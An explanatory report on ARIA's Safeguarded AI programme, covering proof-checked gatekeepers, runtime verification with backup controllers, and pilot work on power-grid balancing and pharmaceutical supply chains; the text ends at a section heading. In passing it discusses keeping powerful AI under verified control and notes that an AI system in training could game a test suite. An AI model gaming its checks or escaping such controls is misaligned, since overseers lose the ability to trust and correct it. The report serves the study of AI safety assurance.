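# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: from verified AI in single domains to gatekeepers across the economy

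## What a gatekeeper is and what ARIA set out to show

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds "high-risk, high-reward" research. The programme originally aimed to let advanced AI run systems such as power grids and supply chains only after someone had proved mathematically that it would keep to agreed limits on harm. The UK formally established ARIA at the start of 2023 with £800m, according to Physics World's *UK creates ‘high-risk, high reward’ research funding agency* (2023). ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in April 2024 and committed £59m to it over four years. In ARIA's launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the programme's first director said he believed AI could have the kind of safety assurance that people expect of nuclear power and passenger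 aviation.

That director was David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern machine learning, joined as scientific director in August 2024, according to t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*. ARIA's programme directors serve fixed terms, usually of three years, and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* announced in April 2026 that Dalrymple had handed over to Nora Ammann. She had helped run the programme from the start and had previously founded Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation that studies intelligent behaviour. Dalrymple remains as technical adviser, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

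*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, divided the work into three strands, each meant to answer a different kind of sceptic. The tooling strand would answer people who think nobody can formally define what "safe" means in the real world. It was to build a language for describing real systems and a program for checking proofs about them. The machine-learning strand, which ARIA cancelled in November 2025, would answer those who think provably safe AI could never compete. It was to train a controller, in simulation, that had proven bounds and still outperformed uncertified rivals. The applications strand would answer those who expect the economy to ignore such AI, by getting an organisation to run a provably safe system in production.

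He also planned to make the tools open source, so that rival developers could check certificates from each other's AI systems. But he planned to keep the machine-learning work inside one secure UK institution, because methods for making an AI system reliably meet a specification would work just as well with a malicious one.

### From world model to deployment

All three strands were meant to produce a gatekeeper, which lets an AI system operate in a given application only if the system has been shown to meet an agreed safety specification. ARIA's publicity described the gatekeeper as an AI that keeps watch over other AIs, but the design in the thesis is closer to a procedure involving several AI systems, many people and one small conventional program.

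Suppose a water company wants an AI system to operate the gates of a reservoir. This example is only an illustration, but Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (May 2026), lists water operations among possible uses. The work starts with a world model, a mathematical description of how the reservoir and its surroundings behave. The model has a state space, which is every configuration they could be in (water level, rainfall, gate positions, who is downstream), and dynamics, the rules for how one configuration leads to the next.

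Hydrologists and engineers would write this model with AI assistants. Dalrymple wanted to fine-tune language models to pull physical parameters out of spreadsheets and technical drawings, extract equations from scientific papers and propose models from raw data. Each proposal would enter a version control system as a patch that a human has to review. He also wanted to limit these assistants to roughly human-level ability. The caution makes sense because the proof takes the model as its ground truth, so no later step in the procedure can correct a bad model.

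Next, the people with a stake in the reservoir agree on a safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. Dalrymple insisted that the specification cover effects in the world, such as flooded houses, and not merely the AI system's outputs. Physical safety cannot be stated purely in terms of a neural network's inputs and outputs, although some other useful properties can, such as its resistance to small tampering with the input.

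The powerful AI comes in only at this stage, when a training loop turns a copy of a frontier model, possibly one far beyond human ability, into a controller for the gates. The loop rewards the controller for being easy to verify as well as for performing well. Another AI system searches for a proof that this controller, acting inside the world model, meets the specification. When verification finds conditions in which the controller fails, those counterexamples go back into training and the search resumes.

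If the search succeeds, it produces a proof certificate, which a small trusted program can check. The idea comes from older work on certifying algorithms. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Similarly, people do not need to understand the AI system that found the proof, because the checker is simple enough for them to verify. Most of the certificates Dalrymple had in mind would support statements of this form: if condition A holds for part of the system at one time, then the probability of B at a later time lies between two stated numbers. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he added that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to game during training than a test suite, since the proof has to cover every case.

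The stakeholders then decide whether to deploy, with the proven bound in front of them. If they agree, the controller goes to work.

So people have to trust the world model, the specification and the checker, but not the most capable AI involved. In August 2024 t3n called gatekeepers purely hypothetical, and noted that formal verification, the established practice of proving things about software, worked only on fairly small systems. Proof search has advanced since then. Google DeepMind spent four weeks using AI agents to prove security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol, with human review at the key stages, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. When the researchers ran the system on older versions with known flaws, the proofs correctly failed. This is decent evidence for the proof-search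 step on software, but not for modelling a physical system such as a river.

### What the proof has to establish

Dalrymple wrote the condition for deployment as a formula. With the symbols partly spelled out, it reads:

```
for every C in I:   E[ trajectory is unsafe | C ]  ≤  p%
```

C is one set of initial conditions, such as a particular water level in a particular season with one gate sticking. I is the family of all plausible such sets, which may be infinite. A trajectory is one complete run of events from that start. E is the expected value, which for something that either happens or doesn't is its probability. The condition therefore means that from every plausible starting point, the chance of an unsafe run is at most p%.

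The words "for every" mean that the controller must meet the risk limit from each starting condition. Suppose there are a thousand starting conditions, and the controller is perfectly safe in 999 of them but floods the town half the time in the last. Averaged over all thousand, the risk is 0.05%, which would pass a limit of 0.1%. The controller still fails under Dalrymple's formula, because the risk from the last starting condition is 50%. Modellers can average over possibilities when they know the odds, as they may for rainfall, but when they can only list the possibilities, the proof has to hold for the worst one. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could express both kinds of uncertainty.

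The thesis also has a worked example of a specification:

```
E over ω [ there is some person v who
           is harmed when the AI controller acts, and
           is not harmed when it does nothing ]  <  10⁻⁴
```

Here ω is one way of filling in all the unknowns, such as the weather and equipment faults. The model runs each ω twice, once with the AI system acting and once with it doing nothing. An ω counts against the AI system only if someone is harmed in the first run but not in the second, and fewer than one in ten thousand may count against it.

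This is stricter than it looks in one respect, because saving ten people does not offset harming an eleventh. It is looser in others. A run in which fifty people are harmed counts the same as a run in which one is. The choice of baseline also matters a great deal, because the AI system can flood a street without breaking the specification if leaving the gates alone in a storm would have flooded it anyway. The number also means little until somebody fixes the length of a run. If a run is a year, 10⁻⁴ is a 0.01% chance a year. If it is a day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is about 3.6%. The formula was only an example, so none of this is a flaw in the approach, but it shows how much of the safety depends on choices that a proof checker cannot assess.

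In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple slightly relaxed what counted as proof. Besides strict upper bounds, an AI system could supply estimates that are guaranteed correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that it also searched adversarially for the worst case. His reason was that nobody knew whether AI could find strict proofs for systems this complicated.

### Why not simply test the system?

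Developers and governments mostly test. Dalrymple compared two common methods with his condition, and put them in similar notation to bring out the difference.

An evaluation samples a model's answers to a finite set of questions and estimates how often they are unsafe. If the estimate is at or below a chosen threshold, the developer ships. An evaluation can reveal a problem but gives little assurance that there is none, because users will send prompts that are not in the set. They will also build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which creates many more untested situations. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the developer ships if they find no unsafe answers. Red-teaming draws on human ingenuity, but it scales badly, and people still can't try everything. Dalrymple told the technology site TNW in *‘British DARPA’ to build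 AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) that approaches built on finite samples guarantee nothing about behaviour at deployment.

Test results since then support the complaint. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has examined, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The UK still relies on testing. In October 2026 the country's AI minister announced evaluations of the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

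Still, the comparison isn't quite like for like. Evals and red-teaming deal with general-purpose models that anyone can ask anything, and nobody has a world model that covers all those uses. A gatekeeper covers one application in an environment that people can describe. Proofs also have gaps in coverage. Tests run on the real system but miss the inputs nobody tried. A proof covers all the inputs in the model, but it misses whatever the modellers left out. Dalrymple acknowledged this when he told TNW that formal verification could rule out software vulnerabilities only under assumptions about how, and how fast, an attacker can interfere with the physical machine.

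### Approval once, or approval at every step

The procedure described so far is certification before deployment. Somebody proves once that the controller meets its specification in every modelled condition, and from then on it acts freely. The gatekeeper determines whether the system may run, but does not check its individual decisions.

Such a proof may be infeasible, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Dalrymple therefore described an alternative, runtime checking, which he took from the black-box simplex architecture. The system has a main controller, a verifier and a backup controller. The backup doesn't optimise for anything and only has to return the system to a safe state. Before each action of the main controller takes effect, the verifier has to establish that the backup would very probably still be able to do this afterwards. If the verifier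 can't establish this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over.

Suppose the reservoir's main controller proposes holding back more water to generate power later. The verifier checks whether, after another ten minutes of holding back, the backup could still lower the level safely even if the storm arrives. If so, the gates stay shut. Otherwise, the backup starts releasing water now, which the previous check has already shown it can do in time. The argument is by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state, and no action goes through unless the next state is recoverable too, so nobody has to understand the main controller.

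Here the gatekeeper governs every action, which limits speed and performance. The verifier has to finish before it is too late to act, and an overcautious verifier that kept switching to the backup would lose most of the benefit of the more capable main controller. A system can also combine the two kinds of checking. Ammann describes a main controller, runtime monitor and backup controller that are certified as a whole before deployment. Dalrymple wanted monitoring even for systems certified in advance, to compare incoming sensor data with the world model and raise an alarm when the two disagree. This monitoring is the main defence against anything the modellers left out.

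### The planned path, and three meanings of "how much"

ARIA planned to spend its £59m on a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain, rather than on gatekeepers for the whole economy. Dalrymple meant to choose the domain by seven criteria, and full deployment there would be worth billions of pounds. The demonstration was meant to bring scientists to agree that AI with quantitative safety guarantees is a workable line of research. On a simple game-theoretic model, that consensus would make it rational for the developers and states competing over AI to agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems. These systems would then be widely used, including to defend society against rogue AIs. In under 15 years, those defences would be good enough to lift the restriction on superhuman AI safely.

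How much would gatekeepers govern, then? One can count AI systems, economic value or decisions, and the same arrangement gives wildly different answers.

Under the proposed agreement, gatekeepers would cover every superhuman AI system for as long as the restriction lasted. These systems could be a small share of all AI systems, because the agreement would not cover ordinary AI, and the share would depend heavily on where the parties drew the line for "superhuman". Without an agreement, coverage would depend on who chose to adopt the method. Dalrymple expected it to appeal in fields where reliability matters, and he named entertainment, media, advertising and sales as fields where reliability mostly does not matter.

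Economic value is the measure that the thesis quantifies. Dalrymple required guaranteed systems to yield more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI could produce in the same period. This report calls that fraction the interim value share. At 5%, gatekeepers would govern all superhuman AI, and the world would forgo up to 95% of the value that AI could have produced without constraints.

Decisions are the hardest of the three to count consistently, because certification in advance examines none of them individually, while runtime checking examines them all. Counting decisions also gives more weight to fast machines. A controller that acts once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year, about as many as 600,000 planning tools that each issue one plan a week.

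## Balancing an electricity grid

Both theses list grid balancing first among the physical systems that AI might run under a guarantee. Balancing means keeping the power generators feed into a grid equal to the power consumers take out, second by second. Grid operators do this today with human judgement, fixed rules and a wide safety margin. They pay for "spinning reserves", power stations that run below full output so they can make up a sudden shortfall. They also keep gas and coal plants running when there is plenty of wind, because those plants are more predictable.

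Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at over £3bn a year. He wrote that control-room staff err on the side of keeping the lights on partly because they have no detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout. A controller with a proven upper limit on the risk of a blackout could let them run with smaller reserves, but only if the limit were tight. If the true risk were one in a million and the best available proof only showed that it was below one in a hundred, the operator would still have to buy the reserves.

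### The seven criteria

Dalrymple set seven criteria for a first application, and the grid does well on most of them.

He wanted a scalable problem, with versions ranging from almost trivial, through those that existing methods handle routinely, to one so large that solving it would change the field. Balancing one generator and one battery is a textbook exercise, while balancing a neighbourhood of a thousand homes is a research problem. At the top of the range, Great Britain is expected to connect millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries within a decade, according to *SAGEflex*, the University of Oxford's page for an ARIA-funded project.

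The problem should be *known in principle*, meaning that its difficulty comes from the number of moving parts rather than from missing science or measurements. The science meets this condition. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) notes that operators have used well-established grid physics and mathematical models for decades. Measurement is weaker. Dalrymple's list of energy tasks includes keeping network models up to date as households install rooftop solar, a task that would not need funding if operators always knew what was connected to their networks.

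For the grid to be predictable in principle, small errors about its starting state should not make the forecast badly wrong. This mostly holds over seconds and minutes, since frequency follows a simple equation. Cascading failures are an exception, because small differences in load can determine which line trips next. A specification can avoid the need to predict how a cascade would unfold by requiring the grid to stay well away from the conditions in which cascades start.

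*Need for high trust.* This criterion requires that unreliability is what currently keeps AI out. The stakes are clearly high enough. Dalrymple cites the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which caused at least eight deaths and billions of euros in losses. The University of Oxford says grid operators have not adopted multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error to act together, because it lacks safety guarantees. That is plausible, but the Oxford team is funded to work on such guarantees, and operators may have other reasons too.

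Frequency and voltage readings leave little room for social bias. Bias could still arise at street level, where a controller that minimises total cost might repeatedly call on the same households because of their location on the network.

*Large-scale relevance.* In the thesis, ARIA asked for benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in its August 2024 call for proposals it asked for a total value of billions. A 10% saving on Britain's balancing costs would be about £300m a year, which would meet the thesis's test immediately and add up to more than £2bn in seven years. Oxford also quotes an estimate of $270bn in avoided network costs to 2040, but that figure is global and covers all smart flexibility, with or without proofs.

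Researchers need a baseline to compare a new controller with, and the grid has one because control rooms already balance it at a known cost.

Knowledge of the network itself is therefore the weakest of the seven, and it is weakest at the edge of the grid, where most new devices are being installed.

### Three seconds

Dalrymple's energy tasks ranged from real-time dispatch to planning transmission lines years ahead. Dispatch, which means choosing which power plants and batteries run when, is the best worked example because mistakes in it cause harm soonest.

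A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. In Britain it is nominally 50 Hz. When a power station fails, the remaining generators keep consumers supplied for a moment by giving up some of their energy of rotation, which slows them down. Let E be the kinetic energy stored in all the rotating machines at the normal frequency f0. This energy grows with the square of the speed, so at frequency f it is E(f/f0)². If the shortfall is ΔP, the machines lose energy at the rate ΔP. Close to the normal frequency, this gives

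```
(2E / f0) · df/dt  =  −ΔP

so    df/dt  =  −f0 · ΔP / (2E)
```

With a loss of 1 GW and stored energy of 150 GVA·s (150 gigajoules), the frequency falls at 50 × 1 / 300, or 0.17 Hz a second. If nothing responds, it is 0.5 Hz below normal after three seconds. These round numbers are illustrative. An actual world model would use the system operator's current values for the stored energy and the largest plausible loss, because the result depends heavily on both. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotor turning in step with the grid, so stored energy tends to fall as they replace gas plants. With half the stored energy, the same loss lowers the frequency by 0.5 Hz in 1.5 seconds.

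Three seconds is too short for anyone in a control room to approve a response to a sudden loss, and probably too short to find a new proof. The response therefore has to be certified in advance. Runtime checking has to happen before the loss, when the controller decides how much reserve to hold.

A simple specification for this grid could be:

```
for every C in I:
   P[ frequency leaves 49.5–50.5 Hz
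      during the next hour | C ]  ≤  10⁻⁸
```

Here C includes demand, the weather, which plants are running and how much charge the batteries hold. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the limit keeps the total risk below one in ten thousand, which Dalrymple gives as a common requirement for dangerous failures in nuclear plants. A full specification would need more clauses, such as his examples that voltage must never drop below a set level and that a set number of minutes of backup power must always be available.

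### What is proved, and when the backup takes over

The rest of the argument relies on the backup controller. Its fast part can be a simple rule that batteries inject power when the frequency falls and absorb power when it rises. Services of this kind already exist. Oxford University Innovation's *GridFlexDC*, a page offering a technology for licensing, describes frequency response as power that arrives in less than a second, up to an agreed capacity.

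If 1 GW of response begins half a second after the loss and reaches full power half a second later, the rotating machines have to supply 0.5 gigawatt-seconds during the delay and another 0.25 while the response builds up. Multiplying the total by f0/(2E) gives a frequency fall of 0.125 Hz, well inside the limit. The proof has to show that the fall stays within the limit for every modelled state in which the reserve and the stored energy are above their minimum levels.

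It also has to show that the grid settles down afterwards. Here engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the system runs. Let x be the deviation from 50 Hz and u the extra power from the controller, and suppose slower plants have already made up the original loss. Then x changes at the rate f0·u/(2E). For the function V = x²,

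```
dV/dt  =  f0 · x · u / E
```

This is negative whenever x and u have opposite signs. So if the controller always adds power when the frequency is low and removes power when it is high, the deviation keeps shrinking. The controller could be a neural network, and a checker would only have to confirm the sign of its output across the permitted range.

A real grid has thousands of interacting variables, as well as delays and limits on equipment, and V must fall in all the states they can jointly produce. Ammann accepts that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She instead favours a neural certificate, in which an AI system learns a function that serves as V and a small trusted program verifies that the function has the required properties. Checking a candidate function takes much less computation than finding one, but may still take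 a very large amount for a national grid.

Once the backup is certified, the main controller proposes a schedule every few minutes, and the verifier has to establish that the backup could still cope if the largest plant failed under that schedule. Suppose 1.2 GW of battery power is in reserve, and the main controller proposes to sell 300 MW of it so that a gas plant can shut down. That would leave 900 MW. If a 1 GW plant then failed, the frequency would drop by about 0.13 Hz in the first second. It would keep falling at 0.017 Hz a second, because 100 MW would still be missing, and would reach 49.5 Hz about 23 seconds after the failure.

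The verifier can therefore approve the sale only if slower reserves are sure to supply the missing 100 MW in time. If it cannot establish this before the schedule takes effect, the backup takes over and keeps the gas plant on. Nothing has gone wrong on the grid at this point, but if the verifier is overcautious, the plant burns extra fuel.

The monitor also compares the real grid with the model. Suppose a small plant trips and the grid loses 300 MW. If the grid has the 150 GVA·s of stored energy that the proof assumes, the frequency should begin to fall at 0.05 Hz a second. If it begins to fall at 0.1 Hz a second, the grid has only half that energy, and the monitor should hand over to the backup and alert the staff. This works only if the backup's proof covers a wider range of conditions than the main controller's. Dalrymple asked for such a backup and accepted that it would perform worse.

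The hardest modelling choice is probably which failures can happen together. Simultaneous failures of two large plants are extremely rare if the plants fail independently, but could account for most of the risk if they share a cause, such as a storm or a software fault. Unless the reserves could cover both plants, one such event every twenty years would be a 5% chance a year, 500 times the limit in the example. The modellers would also have to include cases such as a cyberattack that disables several substations at once, which is Dalrymple's example of an event that tests overlook.

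### What the Oxford team built

In its first phase of applications funding, ARIA offered £5.4m to about ten teams. It asked them to understand their customers' needs, gather data, and draft models and specifications by hand or find existing ones, since the AI tools for this did not yet exist. For the grid, ARIA funded SAGEflex at the University of Oxford, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026 under Thomas Morstyn, a specialist in power system control, with the reinforcement learning researcher Jakob Foerster.

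SAGEflex was a project to coordinate small devices at the edge of the grid. According to the project, the flexibility of these devices could match several large power plants, but there are too many for a central computer to direct. The team set out to build a graded set of test problems and a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and then to extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper workflow. The PSAL Oxford laboratory's project page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two key outputs: a training method called GradMAP and a way of using AI data centres to steady the grid's frequency.

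GradMAP trains a separate neural network for each home. The tests used 1,000 homes, each with one controllable device, which was a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. The homes were connected to the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local distribution network with 123 connection points. Each neural network receives only its own home's data and communicates with nothing else when it acts, so all the coordination has to come from training.

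During training, the software runs the 1,000 policies together and calculates the voltages with an exact model of three-phase alternating current. It then works out how each voltage would change if each home used slightly more or less power, and adjusts the policies to cut costs and reduce violations of the network's limits. Most reinforcement learning methods learn about the grid only from rewards, without using what engineers already know about it.

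Calculating those voltage effects takes a lot of computation, so GradMAP reuses each calculation for several updates, as long as the policies' actions stay close to those it was based on. Training took under 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card, three to five times faster than comparable gradient-based methods. On data not used in training, Zhou and colleagues report operating costs and violations among the lowest of the methods they compared.

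The team also tried to make the device models realistic. GradMAP models battery efficiency with curves fitted to measurements, which show efficiency dropping at low power, whereas studies commonly assume that batteries charge and discharge with constant efficiency. A gatekeeper's world model would need to be similarly realistic.

GradMAP is good evidence for one part of the gatekeeper procedure, training controllers inside an explicit model of the physics, but it doesn't provide the guarantee. The training loop penalises violations so that they become rare or small, and the evidence that they do comes only from tests. Zhou and colleagues claim three contributions, which are scale, training efficiency and the use of exact network physics. They don't claim a proved bound on the chance of a violation. In fairness, the first phase was for defining problems, and while SAGEflex was still running,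 ARIA cancelled the strand that was to supply the proof-finding AI.

The design also makes runtime checking harder. If homes do not communicate, no central verifier can examine their actions before they take effect. One option is to certify all 1,000 networks together in advance. The other is to give each home a range of power use that keeps the voltages safe whatever the neighbours do, and have a local checker enforce it. The second option looks more practical, but the ranges would have to be conservative, which would sacrifice some flexibility.

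For the data-centre work, Zhou and Morstyn used reinforcement learning to cap the power of graphics processors in real time, so that a data centre can respond when the grid's frequency changes. Oxford University Innovation says such services used less than 1% of the contracted capacity in Great Britain in 2024, so the interruption to computing could be small. Zhou has presented a test in which a single A6000 graphics card tracks a demanding real-world signal. This is useful evidence that the hardware can respond, but the test is on a far smaller scale than a data centre that delivers megawatts.

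### Learned controllers that come with guarantees

In other recent work on learned grid control, stronger guarantees cover less of the grid.

*LOOP-MAC* (2023) coordinates a virtual power plant, a group of small devices that acts on the market as a single plant. The last part of each neural network converts its output into a schedule that the device can physically follow, so the schedule needs no feasibility check afterwards. This guarantee covers only the individual devices, so the wires between them could still exceed their limits and the group could still fail to deliver the power it promised. In tests with 100 agents, five rounds of messages followed by a local correction cut the gap between promised and delivered power from 5.1% to 0.75% of the agents' combined power. Each agent needed about 1.1 milliseconds of computation.

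Researchers are still building benchmarks for AI control of whole transmission grids. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) introduced the first one for teams of learned controllers that reroute power and change the output of generators. They developed it with transmission operators, and it runs in simulation. It lets researchers compare performance but does not certify the controllers. According to *Martin Doff-Sotta*, the University of Oxford's page about a researcher who is trying to combine AI with control theory, most AI methods for energy systems lack formal safety guarantees.

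Dalrymple wanted a proved bound on the risk that a learned controller takes a whole grid outside its limits, and none of this work provides one.

### Which decisions the gatekeeper would check

Even a complete gatekeeper for dispatch would govern only some of the decisions that keep a grid running. One reasonable division, following the worked example, is this:

| Time available | Decision | Who or what decides |
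|---|---|---|
| Seconds or less | How batteries and other devices respond to a sudden loss | A controller certified in advance, with no check on each action |
| Minutes | Which plants run and how much reserve to hold | The main controller proposes, and the gatekeeper checks every schedule |
| Hours to days | Prices, trades and contracts for reserve | Markets, whose results enter the model as given |
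| Months to years | New power lines, the acceptable risk of a blackout, and who loses supply first | Operators, regulators and governments |

Operators may prefer a system that only recommends schedules and leaves the decision to staff. The gatekeeper would then check every recommendation, and staff could still reject one that had passed. Ammann lists energy dispatch under decision support and power-electronics firmware under control systems.

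Certifying a controller also doesn't guarantee that the market treats households fairly. GradMAP takes the tariffs for buying and selling electricity as inputs, and Zhou and colleagues leave market design and the fair sharing of profits to others. A certified controller could keep every voltage within limits and still leave some households with most of the battery wear and little of the profit.

### No deployment so far

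There is no public record of a gatekeeper running any part of a grid in production. SAGEflex's listed outputs are research results. ARIA's stretch goal in 2024 was for an operator in some field to be using a guaranteed system in practice by 2028. A second phase worth a little over £8m was to pay two to four teams to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product.

The programme has since turned to cybersecurity. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 starts there and leaves energy until the tools have matured, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists cybersecurity as the programme's open funding track. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so a grid deployment before then looks unlikely.

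Companies are testing AI on real electrical loads without waiting for proofs. In December 2025, National Grid and its partners ran a five-day live trial at a London data centre, where Emerald AI's software managed the power use of 96 NVIDIA processors. Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026) reports cuts of up to 40% while the computing work continued. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* offers the trial's results as evidence and mentions no formal certificate. A failure would have done little harm because 96 processors are too small a load to black out a city, so the trial is weak evidence of whether operators would hand national dispatch to an uncertified system. But it does show how AI could enter the grid one modest load at a time, without anyone having to ask for a proof.

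## Pharmaceutical supply chains and the other first-round projects

ARIA also funded work on supply chains, which are harder to model than a power grid because they depend so much on people's decisions. Engineers can calculate how fast a generator slows down after a fault, but nobody has an equation for whether a supplier will deliver late or admit to a quality problem.

The project was Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply-chains (SAILS). HASH, a start-up founded in 2019, led it with computer scientists at the University of Oxford, according to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025). HASH makes software that combines a company's databases and documents into a single map of its operations. Such a map is useful for building a world model.

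The team concentrated on biopharmaceuticals, where a mistake can harm patients and is often irreversible. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, which describes the 2025 research, gives several reasons why these supply chains have so little slack. Companies often cannot move a medicine from one country to another, even when the two versions are chemically identical, because approvals and labelling rules differ. A documentation error can put a whole batch in quarantine. Manufacturers also make some of the newest therapies from the patient's own cells, so they cannot keep spares.

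### What supply-chain staff told HASH

HASH conducted more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) reports early findings from the first 35 or so people. The most important finding for anyone building a gatekeeper is that planners carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads. Their companies have large planning systems, but staff connect these with spreadsheets and settle trade-offs in meetings. They also routinely override the software, for instance because they know its forecasts are biased in certain markets or that it doesn't yet include a new tariff.

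In ARIA's interview *HASH* (June 2026), HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, said that a supply chain that looks like a 10-step process may contain 50 steps, 20 branches and several escalation policies. A gatekeeper that used the 10-step version could produce a valid proof that doesn't apply to the real supply chain. Ciaran Morinan, the chief technology officer, also said people could take a while to discover that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification".

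HASH built a library of supply-chain processes and worked with Oxford and other ARIA-funded teams to translate them into mathematical models. Many companies restrict access to their data, so HASH also generated synthetic data for its prototypes. Synthetic data can show that the software works, but it contains only the patterns its makers thought to include. HASH accepts that it needs real data to validate a product for a particular customer.

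The interviews are good evidence that these obstacles exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are, because HASH mostly doesn't count how many people held each view. HASH also has a commercial interest in finding that companies need to unify their data, since its software does that. Some findings go against its interests, though. Many interviewees did not want full automation in the near term, and larger firms were reluctant to adopt outside AI tools.

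### Six possible applications

HASH describes six applications in detail, and refrigerated transport is the easiest to picture as a gatekeeper problem. Many medicines have to stay between 2 and 8°C. Sensors travel with each shipment, but staff usually react only after the temperature has left the permitted range, and then have to work out whether the product is still usable. HASH proposes an AI system that would forecast a breach and reroute the shipment, or pause it until the temperature is stable. The world model would include conditions along each route, how fast the product degrades and whether replacements are available.

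Suppose a pallet of vaccine reaches an airport with 20 hours of cooling left, and must still clear customs and travel for 12 hours. If customs takes more than eight hours in 5% of cases, sending the pallet on carries a 5% risk of spoiling the vaccine. A gatekeeper with a 1% limit on that risk would reject this plan, but it could approve a stop in the airport's cold store.

HASH's draft safety rules for this application show how hard it is to write a specification. One rule is that the system must always correctly detect a temperature breach. No system can guarantee this, because sensors fail, so the rule needs to state a probability. Another is that the system must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a breach. Taken literally, this forbids a slightly warmer but much faster route, even if the clinic at the other end is about to run out of stock. In that case the rule conflicts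 with another, that the system should meet patients' overall needs. One benefit of formalising these early plain-English drafts would be to expose such conflicts before anyone relies on the system.

A second application is responding to sudden shortages. The AI system would choose between measures such as faster shipping, extra production and moving stock from one market to another. Ink & Switch, a software research laboratory, gives the example of a pandemic surge in vaccine demand that coincides with labour shortages at a factory and limited refrigerated transport. In such a case, a choice that looks sensible locally can cause failures several tiers downstream. HASH therefore wants the system to estimate the harm to every other product that competes for the same factories and freight. These estimates require a much bigger world model, but without them a gatekeeper could certify a plan that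 protects the supply of one medicine by creating a shortage of another.

In manufacturing, an AI system would recommend settings such as mixing time and temperature when a company moves a new drug from the laboratory to the factory. The manufacturing project is the closest of the six to ordinary engineering. Equipment has known limits on temperature, pressure and stirring speed, and a simple program can reject any recipe that exceeds them. Predicting whether the resulting batch will be good is harder, because the prediction depends on how well the model captures the chemistry or biology.

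HASH also proposes systems to set production schedules, spot contractors whose quality is slipping, and plan factory capacity 5 to 10 years ahead. Capacity planning is probably the least suited to a strong guarantee. HASH acknowledges that uncertainty grows over such a period, so the system could give only probabilities under different assumptions.

HASH's estimates of the benefits come mostly from consultancies. One is that the industry loses more than $35bn a year worldwide to temperature breaches. Nobody has measured how much of that loss a gatekeeper would prevent.

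### What a guarantee costs in stock

A stronger guarantee can be expensive even if the proof is free. Suppose hospitals order an average of 600 units of a medicine a month from a distributor, with a standard deviation of 60, and new stock takes a month to arrive. To keep the chance of running out during that month under 0.1%, the distributor holds safety stock, meaning stock beyond the average demand.

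If the distributor knows that demand follows a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), it needs 3.09 standard deviations of safety stock, or about 185 units. If it knows only the mean and the variance, the guarantee has to hold for every distribution that fits them. Cantelli's inequality gives the worst case. With σ for the standard deviation and k for the safety stock,

```
P[ demand ≥ mean + k ]  ≤  σ² / (σ² + k²)

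σ² / (σ² + k²) = 0.001   gives   k = 60 × √999  ≈  1,900 units
```

The distributor now needs about ten times as much safety stock.

A better formula would not help, because one possible pattern of demand does require this much. If hospitals order 598 units in 999 months out of 1,000 and about 2,500 in the remaining month, the mean is still 600 and the standard deviation is still 60. The distributor could rule out this contrived pattern if its records showed ordinary monthly variation, but ordinary variation plus a rare surge is much harder to rule out. If a surge has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring each month, independently of other months, ten years of records have an 89% chance of containing none.

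The guarantee that requires less stock assumes that demand is normally distributed. If the distributor holds 185 units and this assumption is wrong, the proof is still valid on its own terms, but the same inequality allows the actual chance of running out to be as high as 9.5%, or 95 times the limit.

The distributor can therefore hold less stock if it knows more about demand. If it can show that the distribution of demand has a single peak, the sharper one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality reduces the requirement to about 1,260 units. The distributor could also cap orders at 1,000 units a month, and then 400 units of safety stock would always be enough, but the cap would only hide the shortage if it left patients without medicine.

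A larger safety stock also leaves medicines with less shelf life when they are sold. At 600 units a month, each unit waits more than three months in the warehouse with a safety stock of 1,900, compared with about nine days with a stock of 185. HASH notes that many customers insist on a minimum remaining shelf life, such as six months. A medicine that lasts nine months would then be too old to sell to those customers, so the stock needed for the stronger guarantee against shortages would violate another part of the specification.

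Grid operators face the same trade-off when they decide how much reserve to hold, but physics rules out many possibilities for them, and nothing similar limits hospital orders. Buyers who expect a shortage may order more than they need, so demand depends partly on what they think the distributor will do. A gatekeeper that approves rationing could therefore cause a surge in orders that its world model rates as unlikely.

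### Certified advice and certified control

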